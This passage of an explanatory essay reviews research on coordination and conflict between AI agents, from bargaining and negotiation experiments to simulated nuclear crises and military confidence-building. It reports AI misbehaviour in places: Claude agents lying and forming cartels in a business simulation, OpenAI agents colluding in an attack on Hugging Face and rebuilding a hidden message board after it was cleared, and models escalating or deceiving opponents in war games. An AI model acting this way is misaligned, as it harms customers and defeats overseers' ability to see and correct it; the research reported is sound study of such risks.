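|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Less inequality | 0.12 |
| Largest total | Either | 0.69 |
| Either | Less inequality | 0.91 |
| Less inequality | Largest total | 0.92 |

Flexibility on either side prevented most of the loss. The last row shows that the same two rigid standards worked well together when the players swapped roles, so different standards do not always lead to a clash.

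However, an agent that accepts either standard will follow whichever one a stubborn opponent insists on, so developers still have a reason to build stubborn agents.

Language models have since played similar games. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports a repeated version of the concert game in which each model played against itself. By the end, Claude 3.5 chose the same concert as its copy almost every time, while Llama 3.1 remained largely uncoordinated. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on games between different models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, larger models kept cooperating with each other, but every pair that included one particular small model ended with both sides defecting, because the small model defected and its partner responded in kind. A system that cooperates well with its peers may therefore still end up in conflict with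 a simpler one.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models were about equally good at competing, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was the best predictor of how often it cooperated. Rates also changed between versions, falling from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive releases of OpenAI's smaller models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% in one line of Google models. Two agents that work well together could therefore stop doing so after an update.

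Differences in forgiveness could also matter. Google's Gemini 3 models cooperated less than 3% of the time in the round after an opponent defected, so one misunderstood move could end cooperation permanently. Most of the Claude models cooperated in 4% to 9% of such cases.

But cooperative models did not demand less when they bargained. When models played each other, their demands mostly fell between 32% and 51% of what was available. Two demands in this range nearly always add up to no more than the total. This is encouraging, although an even split is an obvious choice in simple games, and Torges is more worried about cases where the two sides' positions differ. Only 16 models, most of them cheaper ones, played each other. The strongest models played against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

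### Negotiations between models from different developers

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a price, and only the buyer knew how much demand there would be for the product. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time. They took about three rounds on average, while perfectly rational parties would have needed 1.25. If delay reduces the gain from a deal, as Liang and Xu assumed, the extra rounds destroyed 21% to 34% of the possible gain.

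When two models from the same developer negotiated, the buyer got on average 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. If an Alibaba buyer held to its usual 70% and an OpenAI seller to its usual 60%, their demands would add up to 130% and they would never agree. The high rate of agreement suggests that such pairs usually compromised. When Liang and Xu paired the developers' strongest models and swapped their roles as buyer and seller, the division of the gain shifted by 7 to 18 percentage points.

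This weakens the case that different bargaining habits lead to conflict, at least in ordinary trade. But the 98.9% combines same-developer and mixed pairs, so mixed pairs may have failed more often. Liang and Xu also told the models how likely each level of demand was, so buyer and seller started with the same probabilities and the prior selection problem could not arise. A developer that finds its agents giving up 18 points to a rival's could also train them to concede less, which would make agreements harder to reach.

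In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models bargained with simulated suppliers, and only 73 of 12,060 negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. But the suppliers followed set patterns of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how models from different developers would bargain with each other.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Aghazada et al., 2026) found lower rates of agreement, averaging between 70% and 89% depending on the buyer's model. Most of the simulated markets allowed deception. Some models, especially smaller ones, also bargained erratically. One buyer offered $480, then $475, then $450, and then $480 again. Failed deals in these tests may therefore reflect poor negotiating rather than incompatible habits. The tests also used old models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and newer ones may negotiate better.

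Mixing models can worsen coordination even when the models share a goal. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed teams, five of which combined different model families. All six coordinated worse than teams of identical models, by 3.3 percentage points on average. They mostly made up for this on other parts of the task, and five of the six finished within 0.8 points of the overall score expected from their members.

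*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports that in the cooperative card game Hanabi, teams that mixed Grok 3 Mini with OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher than teams of only the weaker model and lower than teams of only the stronger one. Older game-playing programs did much worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. Language models therefore seem to adapt to unfamiliar partners better than the kind of small programs that Stastny and colleagues tested.

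### Evidence from human players

When Torges wrote in 2021, there was little evidence from AI, so the article drew on the ultimatum game, in which people from different cultures make very different offers. Torges also cites a meta-analysis that found systematic cultural differences in how people respond to offers, but not in the offers they make. Such a difference could cause bargaining to fail. If everyone offers 40% but people in one culture refuse anything below 45%, a visitor who offers 40% there will get nothing.

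This is weak evidence about AI. Most of these figures come from people playing within their own culture, so they show that habits differ but not what happens when people with different habits play each other. Studies that pair players from different cultures have the problem of distrust between strangers, mentioned earlier. People also learn their habits over many years in a society, which only loosely resembles training a model. Tests with AI agents can at least remove the effect of distrust, because researchers can hide from each agent who built the other.

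### How experts rank the risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The five risks that the experts considered most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks were not among them.

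The experts put the chance of a catastrophe above 5% for all 24 risks, including the lowest-ranked, even assuming practical safety measures. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a lasting market crash caused by trading agents might count.

These figures are averages of personal beliefs, and the experts may have imagined different disasters for the same risk. Multi-agent risks also include problems other than conflict, such as collusion. The survey gives regulators a reason not to ignore the subject, but it doesn't show whether agents are more likely to clash or to collude, as in Anthropic's pricing experiment.

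### From today's agents to far more powerful ones

The experiments show that today's agents can damage each other's work when their owners give them incompatible orders, and that a group of users often does worse with separate agents than with a single agent. They provide much weaker evidence that agents from different developers usually fail to reach a deal. When such agents negotiated, their differences mostly affected who gained and how long the talks took.

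The behavior of far more powerful systems is harder to predict, but the results so far give some reason for optimism. Mythos 5 made peace much more often than older Claude models did, and in Liang and Xu's negotiations the strongest models captured 98.9% of the possible gain, compared with 91.0% for the weakest group. If this trend continues, better models may settle most disputes that developers fail to foresee. But cooperation does not rise steadily with each new model, as the decline among OpenAI's smaller models shows.

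Even a low failure rate could be too high if the stakes were large enough. If powerful systems reached agreement in 98.9% of disputes and each failure led to a war, the chance of at least one war over 100 independent disputes would be 67% (1 − 0.989¹⁰⁰). They might fail far less often, but experiments on ordinary trade cannot measure how often they would fail when a single mistake is irreversible.

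The tests also leave out much of what worries Torges. The agents could usually try again after a failure, and none had committed itself to a demand before the talks began. Simulated nuclear crises have higher fictional stakes, but the models face no real consequences. The theory explains why a catastrophic clash is possible, and the experiments show that some of the conditions that could lead to one, such as false beliefs about hostility, occur in practice. Nobody has observed such a catastrophe, so its likelihood can only be inferred.

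A better test would repeat Anthropic's coding experiment with agents from three developers and include some moves the agents could not undo. If nearly all the runs still ended in a truce before any agent made such a move, the optimists would have much stronger evidence. If mixed groups fought more than groups of copies of one agent, that would be evidence that developers need to do more than test their own systems alone.

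## Whether systems come to fit together without anyone planning it

Developers who don't foresee conflict might still build compatible systems by accident. If this happened reliably, most of the measures described so far would be unnecessary. Torges considers it possible, but thinks compatibility is more likely if developers plan for it. Developers might fix clashes as they appear, build systems so similar that they bargain alike, or all buy the same negotiating component from another company. Mergers for unrelated reasons, discussed earlier, would also leave fewer systems to clash. Later experiments suggest that agents might also develop shared conventions on their own.

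### Fixing clashes as they appear

Suppose two developers' agents keep failing to agree on delivery dates. Customers complain, and each developer adjusts its agent until the deals go through, perhaps without learning why they failed. If more powerful versions behave the same way, they will be compatible too. For this to work, clashes must be frequent, visible and mild enough that everyone can try again. Each system must also change slowly enough that the other developer's fix keeps working.

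Anthropic corrected one problem between agents by changing how it trained its models. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Claude models began to lie, form cartels and refuse refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses run by AI agents. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to two kinds of training, one on business tasks and one on resisting hostile agents. It left both out for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

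But a fix for one problem can cause another. A model that has not learned to resist hostile agents may be easier to exploit. Training models to cooperate has risks too. OpenAI believes that teaching its models to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to each other during the attack on Hugging Face.

That attack also shows how much a developer can miss. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI cleared the agents' hidden message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set up another. The company had switched off its monitoring for these tests, so it might notice more in normal use. Still, a break-in at another company eventually attracts attention, but a failed negotiation may not,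 because it can look like ordinary business. The fights between coding agents give more reason for optimism, because Anthropic noticed similar behaviour in real use and then designed an experiment to study it.

Fixes can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's August 2026 study compared six Claude models, and by the end of that month the company had published test results for a seventh, Opus 5. If one developer needs four months to notice a mismatch and release a fix, and another replaces its model every three months, the fix will suit a model that is no longer current.

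New versions of a model do not always behave like old ones. Anthropic had groups of agents spend 12 hours writing a computer game together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned many of those changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this mostly by keeping to their own files, while Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Another system that had adapted to one of these models would have had to adapt again to the next.

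Groups of agents running on larger models do not always agree more often, either. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) had groups of agents try to agree on a meaningless label. They used three versions of the Qwen2.5 model, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). When agents could remember earlier rounds, groups using the smallest and largest versions reached agreement by the end of all 18 runs, but those using the middle version did so in only 6.

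Agents could in principle adapt without waiting for their developers, but the AI Village gives little reason to expect that they will. In this long-running project, 27 agents now work on shared and individual goals. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes agents that write down lessons, fail to consult them and later rediscover them. Giving the agents a searchable history did not solve the problem.

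Even when trial and error works well, it can't prevent the first clash of a new kind. This is a minor problem when the agents are arranging deliveries but a serious one when they control weapons.

### Systems that resemble each other

Language models from different developers learn from much of the same text and make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so models' errors may become more alike as the models improve.

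Shared errors could ease the prior selection problem. In the earlier example of a threat, the systems lost the assets because they started from different probabilities. An estimate that both knew they shared would have saved the assets, even if it was badly wrong. However, the models had much the same information about the questions they forecast, while bargaining often depends on secrets and on instructions from different owners.

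It is less clear how similar the models are when a question has no correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to many models and found that different developers' models often gave strikingly similar responses. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original study used answers to unrelated requests as its comparison. Answers to the same request look alike even when they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs passed the original study's threshold for similarity. The models' answers passed it two to three times as often, but the critique does not settle whether the effect is real.

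Copies of one model certainly behave alike. When Anthropic asked Claude agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents across more than one run called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, each agent could create anything impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program.

Whether such similarity prevents conflict depends on what the systems have in common. Systems that follow the same rule of fairness are compatible, but two systems that both bargain hard will clash, for example when each holds out for 60% of what they are dividing.

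Similarity also causes trouble when agents would do better by making different choices. Ten delivery agents that all pick the fastest road will block it, while drivers with different habits would spread out. In the case described earlier, Anthropic's agents flooded the job queue in much the same way.

Similar training does not always produce similar behaviour either. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which programs learned to set prices. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the programs settled on different prices, depending on how they had interacted early on.

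*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models can make matching choices without communicating. More than 20 models answered questions with several possible answers, aiming to choose what the others would choose. The models did about as well as people on one set of questions and clearly worse on another, where the obvious answer depended on culture. Groups of models from the same family did better than mixed groups. More reasoning didn't help, and one model often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list, although the order was random.

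The more alike systems are, the more easily a failure can spread. Anderson warns that anything in a shared codebase that makes one agent misbehave may do the same to every similar agent that works there. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent justified continuing by noting that its peers were doing the same. Developers who rely on similarity to prevent conflict would therefore have to accept a greater risk that many systems fail together.

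### Conventions that agents develop themselves

People often settle on conventions that nobody planned, and groups of language models can do so too. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of one model meet in random pairs and each name a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its last five meetings and had no information that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had adopted a single letter by the fifteenth round.

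Critics argued that the models might already have known the game from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that groups not only agreed but also favoured certain letters, even when individual agents had no preference at the start. But some conventions do have a simple cause. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that agents running on several models agreed immediately because all of them chose the first name on the list. When each agent saw the names in a different order, they still agreed, but took longer.

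Groups also do not always reach full agreement. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), the number of competing conventions fell quickly, but only a minority of groups settled on a single convention during the period studied.

A bigger difficulty is that separate groups can settle on different conventions. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that chose between the words "her" and "his". Groups running on Qwen and Phi models settled on "her", while those running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although individual agents had started with nearly identical preferences. For a similar pattern among people, Anagnou and Salge cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages. Almost all landowners and labourers within a village divided the harvest on the same terms, but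 the terms differed between otherwise similar villages. Two marketplaces for AI agents could likewise each be peaceful, yet an agent that moved from one to the other might have its usual offers refused.

When a group contains different models from the start, the outcome depends on the models. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed three models from the same family in equal numbers and gave each model's agents a different meaningless starting label. The agents received no reward for agreeing. In all seven families tested, the group most often adopted the most capable model's label. When the three models were similar in size but came from different families, the group adopted their labels 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, not far from the one in three expected by chance.

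Saab and Abdallah's tests show that a model can coordinate well with its copies and badly with other models. Agents running on a model called Yi nearly always agreed among themselves, but when two Yi agents joined eight Qwen agents, no agreement lasted. In another mixed group, Yi agents saw other models' labels about a thousand times and adopted them in at most 3% of cases. The models tested were mostly smaller and older than those Minegishi and colleagues used, so newer models may coordinate better in mixed groups.

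In all these games, no player does better under one label than another. Bargaining is harder, because each convention favours someone. If the strongest model's habits prevailed in bargaining too, its developer would get the rule it prefers without having to release its system first, and developers of weaker models might train their agents to resist that rule.

A 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes comes closer to a real conflict of interest. As Anagnou and Salge describe it, twelve copies of one model decided over the twelve rounds of each game how much to give each other. The better-scoring half survived, and new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and declined among GPT-4o agents, while groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents often collapsed. When agents could punish each other at their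 own expense, the Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, but the Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

Those models are now old, but later work has also found large differences between models. Anagnou and Salge report that in a game where players contribute to a common fund, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated far less than some older types of model. This fits Affonso's finding that cooperation varies widely between developers' models and can change from one version to the next.

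Anagnou and Salge add that these experiments reveal little about agents in ordinary use, because the researchers supplied the goals and rewards. A purchasing agent might have instructions to "get a good deal" and also a tendency from training to help whoever it talks to. It has no score for weighing one against the other, so nobody can predict from the games what conventions such agents would form.

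### A negotiating service that everyone buys

Another company might sell a negotiating component so good that every developer builds it into their agents. Developers would adopt it to close more deals, and their agents would become compatible as a side effect.

One supplier could come to dominate such a market. Suppose two agents close a deal 95% of the time if they use the same service and 80% if they use different ones. If service X has 60% of the market, its customers close 89% of their deals (0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80), and customers of its rival close 86%. Some of the rival's customers therefore switch to X, which widens the gap. The supplier would also learn faster than a developer could, because its records would cover both sides of many failed deals.

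However, the service that wins the most customers may not be the most peaceful one. A service that insists on 60% of the gains does well against agents that accept less, so it attracts customers while it is rare. As it spreads, copies of it negotiate with each other more often, and those negotiations fail because both sides demand 60%. The supplier would then have a reason to change it, if customers notice the deals they have missed.

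Some existing products could grow into such a service. Mastercard's Agent Pay and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol already handle payments, identity and messages between agents from different companies, but they don't decide which terms an agent should accept. A company that runs one of these systems could offer to settle terms as well.

A common service would probably cover shopping and deliveries before anything more dangerous, because the developers of the most powerful systems, and the governments that use them, have good reasons not to leave vital decisions to an outside supplier. The service could help competing sellers keep prices high, and a single fault in it would affect every customer.

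### Cheap ways to make compatibility more likely

Publishing reports of failures would help developers learn from clashes they did not foresee. They could also add the results of test negotiations with other developers' agents to their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anderson found almost no tests involving several agents in system cards. The only ones were Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests for Opus 5. Developers already write system cards, so the main extra cost would be running the tests.

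The AI Village suggests that publication alone may achieve little. Kozobarich also describes TerraLingua, a simulated world where agents could leave written records for others. The records made knowledge more stable only when later agents read and reused them. Reports of failed negotiations should therefore go to the engineers who train the next model, with enough detail to turn each failure into a test. Developers could also announce changes in how their agents bargain and keep old versions available for a few months, so that others have time to adapt.

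A single instruction may sometimes be enough. Aharon and colleagues told their models to choose the answer most culturally relevant to people, and the models then matched or surpassed human performance on both sets of questions. Developers could test whether a similar instruction helps agents settle on the same fair division, though agreeing will be harder when each side prefers a different division.

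Marketplace operators could also introduce a convention through the agents with the most connections. In simulations by Passaro and colleagues, a small group that never gave up its own convention could convert everyone else. On the network with the most uneven connections, the group typically had to include 3% of all agents if its members held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had few connections. An attacker could use the same method to replace a peaceful convention with a harmful one, so operators would need to protect their best-connected agents first.

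## Conflict between the AI systems of rival states

Trial and error is least likely to make systems compatible when they belong to rival armed forces. These systems may not interact seriously until a crisis, when a single mistake could start a war. Military AI developers know that their systems will face an opponent, but secrecy prevents them from learning how the opponent's systems will react. No regulator has authority over both sides, and rival states are very unlikely to build a joint system.

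### How a clash could outrun the people in charge

Rules for uncrewed weapons can each make sense on their own and together start a battle that neither side wanted. Suppose two navies send uncrewed boats to patrol the same strait. Navy A's boats switch on their targeting radar when a foreign vessel comes within five kilometres. Navy B's boats treat targeting radar as preparation for an attack and jam it. Navy A's boats treat jamming as the start of an attack and fire. If each reaction takes two seconds, a boat that drifts too close can cause a shot six seconds later, before any officer has read the first alert.

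Other boats may then join in. In the flash crash of 2010, an exchange could pause trading for everyone, but nobody can pause both navies' boats. Either navy could make its own boats wait for an officer's approval, but it might lose them if the other navy's boats don't wait.

A simulator could reveal the problem if it contained both navies' real software. But B could study A's software to learn which approaches A's boats fail to notice, so A won't hand it over. A neutral laboratory would not help much. Companies can let outsiders test their models partly because courts can punish a leak, and rival states have no such court. So each navy can only build an imitation of the other's boats, using information from spies and sensor data. The imitation will leave out any reaction that nobody suspected, which is the kind most likely to cause an accident.

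### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Two studies from 2024 gave early evidence on how AI systems behave in a military crisis. As Payne recounts in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Such studies mostly used single decisions or simple payoffs, so they could not show how a long crisis develops.

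Payne, of King's College London, had AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and each model chose without seeing the other's choice. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the model that had the accident was told it was unintended.

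In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening an all-out nuclear strike. The models differed considerably:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened an all-out strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war | Games won against other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 8 of 12 |
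| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 4 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 6 of 12 |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme action. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and lost all four that it played against other models. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. In one of these eight games it showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini expected a conventional attack next. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. A state that watches a rival's system in calm conditions may learn little about how it will act when it is about to lose.

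### What the games reveal about real systems

These escalation rates are a poor guide to how often real systems would escalate. In each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, so a model that made a concession usually lost territory. One side's gain was the other's loss, so the two sides had few shared losses to avoid by compromising. In a real nuclear war, both sides could lose almost everything.

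Other features of the design may have encouraged escalation. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. The models could announce intentions and make public statements, but each saw the other's only after both had acted, and they had no private channel for explaining an accident. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the other scenario details. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every pattern with confidence, and that newer models may behave differently.

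Payne points out that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. But armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support, where it might influence a human leader's judgement. The games had no human leaders who could reject a model's advice. They are also weak evidence about narrower programs, such as those on the patrol boats.

Comparisons between the models are more informative, because all three played by the same rules. In a scenario about defending an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the crisis escalated to the threat of an all-out strike within 16 turns. A state that tests its system only against a copy of itself could therefore be dangerously wrong about how a crisis with a rival's system would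 unfold.

### Rules for what the other side can see

Rival states can reduce the risk of conflict between their AI systems, without sharing software, by agreeing on how the systems will behave when they are within sight of each other. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, considers a blanket ban on AI technologies unrealistic, so it wants the international community to work on reducing the risks.

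The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is one model for preventing conflict between rival states' AI systems. American and Soviet warships had often harassed each other, and some had collided. The agreement required captains to keep their distance, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks on the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met regularly to discuss complaints. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2021).

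Under such an agreement, the two navies in the strait might promise to keep their boats six kilometres apart and never to point targeting radar at each other. Either promise would have prevented the shot. Each navy could use its own sensors to check that the other was complying, without seeing the other's code. The navies might not foresee every dangerous reaction, but they could add a rule after each near miss.

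Confidence-building measures for autonomous weapons have received little attention. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop on these measures, part of a project the charity had supported with a $100,000 grant. One participant believed that people had spent more hours thinking about them that day than in all the time before.

States could also mark zones where autonomous weapons may not operate, such as a strip on each side of a disputed border. Satellites and radar can detect a drone in the zone, but they can't easily show whether a person is steering it. A ban on all uncrewed vehicles there would be easier to verify, though it would also exclude harmless ones.

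Advance notice of tests works in a similar way. If a navy announces that 200 drones will practise in a certain area on Tuesday, its rival has less reason to mistake them for an attack. The announcement reveals the time and place but not how the drones make decisions. But a state could use an announced test as cover for a real attack, so its rival will probably stay on alert.

### Hotlines and the US–China talks

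A hotline lets one government explain that its system did something unintended. This would have been useful in Payne's simulations, where accidents happened in 86% of games and the opponent could not distinguish them from deliberate attacks. But a government planning an attack could also use the hotline to falsely claim that its first move was an accident. In one game, Gemini planned to exploit an accident that had made it look more willing to take risks. A government's explanation is easier to believe if it also recalls the forces involved.

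A phone call also takes minutes, so it can't prevent the shot in the strait. It can only help stop the fight from spreading, and only if the remaining weapons don't fire before people have had time to talk.

The United States and China began to set up a communication channel for AI incidents in 2026. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, both governments announced the channel and another round of talks for November, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

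US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that a planned US-China channel would carry rapid warnings about serious AI incidents. The talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). An official who receives a warning at night needs to know whom to contact. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before a crisis begins.

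### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites this as evidence that even these two rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war. Each state can follow the rule by changing its own launch procedures, so neither has to show the other its software.

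The rule prevents an AI system from launching a nuclear weapon by itself, but AI may still produce the warning that a person acts on. A leader with only a few minutes to decide may trust that warning. The same article therefore suggests that states could also agree to involve humans in early-warning systems.

Bessent has described a broader agreement between Donald Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen in November 2026. He said both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two presidents might not consider a patrol by uncrewed boats "major", even though such a patrol could start a fight that leads to a major operation.

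### The UN decision to draft rules

In November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. They left open whether the rules will be legally binding.

A conference of 128 states in Geneva could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. The conference works by consensus, so either country could block a binding text again.

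The US and China also disagree about global rules for AI. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain it, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A narrow agreement between two militaries may therefore be easier to reach than a treaty.

Even a binding treaty might not prevent clashes between systems if it only required human approval for attacks. Two drones that can't fire without approval could still chase and jam each other until their commanders believed an attack had begun.

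### Whether states would cheat

States may not keep promises that others can't check. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that lying is easier when a technology reveals little about its owner's plans. A drone that waits for approval looks exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the approval step overnight.

Rules about distance, radar and zones largely avoid this problem, because they concern behaviour that the other side can observe. Human control is much harder to check, but a state may have its own reasons to maintain it. Suppose an accidental war would cost each state 100. A state whose weapons fire without approval gains 3 from their speed if its rival's weapons wait, and the rival loses 3. Each state that automates its weapons also adds two percentage points to the risk of accidental war. The table gives the expected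 results for A and B, in that order:

| | B keeps people in control | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in control | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| A automates | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

Each state does better by automating, whatever the other does, so both end up with −4 when they could have had 0 if neither had automated. A promise not to automate is then worth little without inspection. But if automating adds five points to the risk, a state gains 3 from speed and loses 5 from the greater danger of war, so it does better to keep people in control even if its rival cheats.

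Good evidence about accidents could therefore partly replace inspection. But it would have to convince generals, and those who believe the first shot decides a war will value speed at far more than 3.

A rival that keeps small promises may still break large ones. In Payne's games, Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but went further than announced in 60% to 70% of its more serious moves. Still, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) notes that even adversaries agreed on rules during earlier periods of tension and military innovation. Rules make violations easier to condemn, because without them states can always disagree about what counts as normal behaviour.

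### Whether states gain from seeming unpredictable

A state may not want its rival to know how its AI systems will react. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a leader can gain by seeming irrational, because opponents may back down from someone who might do anything. Automation can have a similar effect. Payne cites a 2025 experimental study by Schwartz and Horowitz, which found that nuclear threats may be more believable when automated systems back them, because people are less able to call them off. A state in a commitment race could therefore see human control as a weakness.

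The simulated crises give this strategy little support. Gemini described unpredictability as useful in 29% of its turns and won the fewest games. Opponents distrusted it but did not reliably back down. GPT-5.2 never reasoned this way and won more often, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

States can also be unpredictable about some things and predictable about others. A government may want its rival to wonder whether it would fight for an island, but it gains nothing if the rival's boat misclassifies a routine turn as an attack. Rules on distance and radar can make such errors less likely without revealing whether the government would fight. This argument is weaker when a government deliberately uses the danger of an accident to frighten its rival, because safer encounters would reduce its leverage.

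### What each side must know

Military developers can follow rules on distance, radar or zones without knowing how the rival's system works. But the officers who negotiate these rules must know which of their own system's actions could look like an attack. They must also be willing to tell the other side which actions alarm them, even though each admission reveals a little about how their own forces react.

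Hotline staff must be able to find out within minutes what their country's systems did and whether anyone ordered it, so they need access to records that armed forces usually keep secret even from other parts of their government. Commanders need to know how often the AI's warnings are wrong, or their approval will be a formality. Political leaders must understand the risk of accidental war well enough to give up some speed, even when they can't confirm that their rival has done the same.
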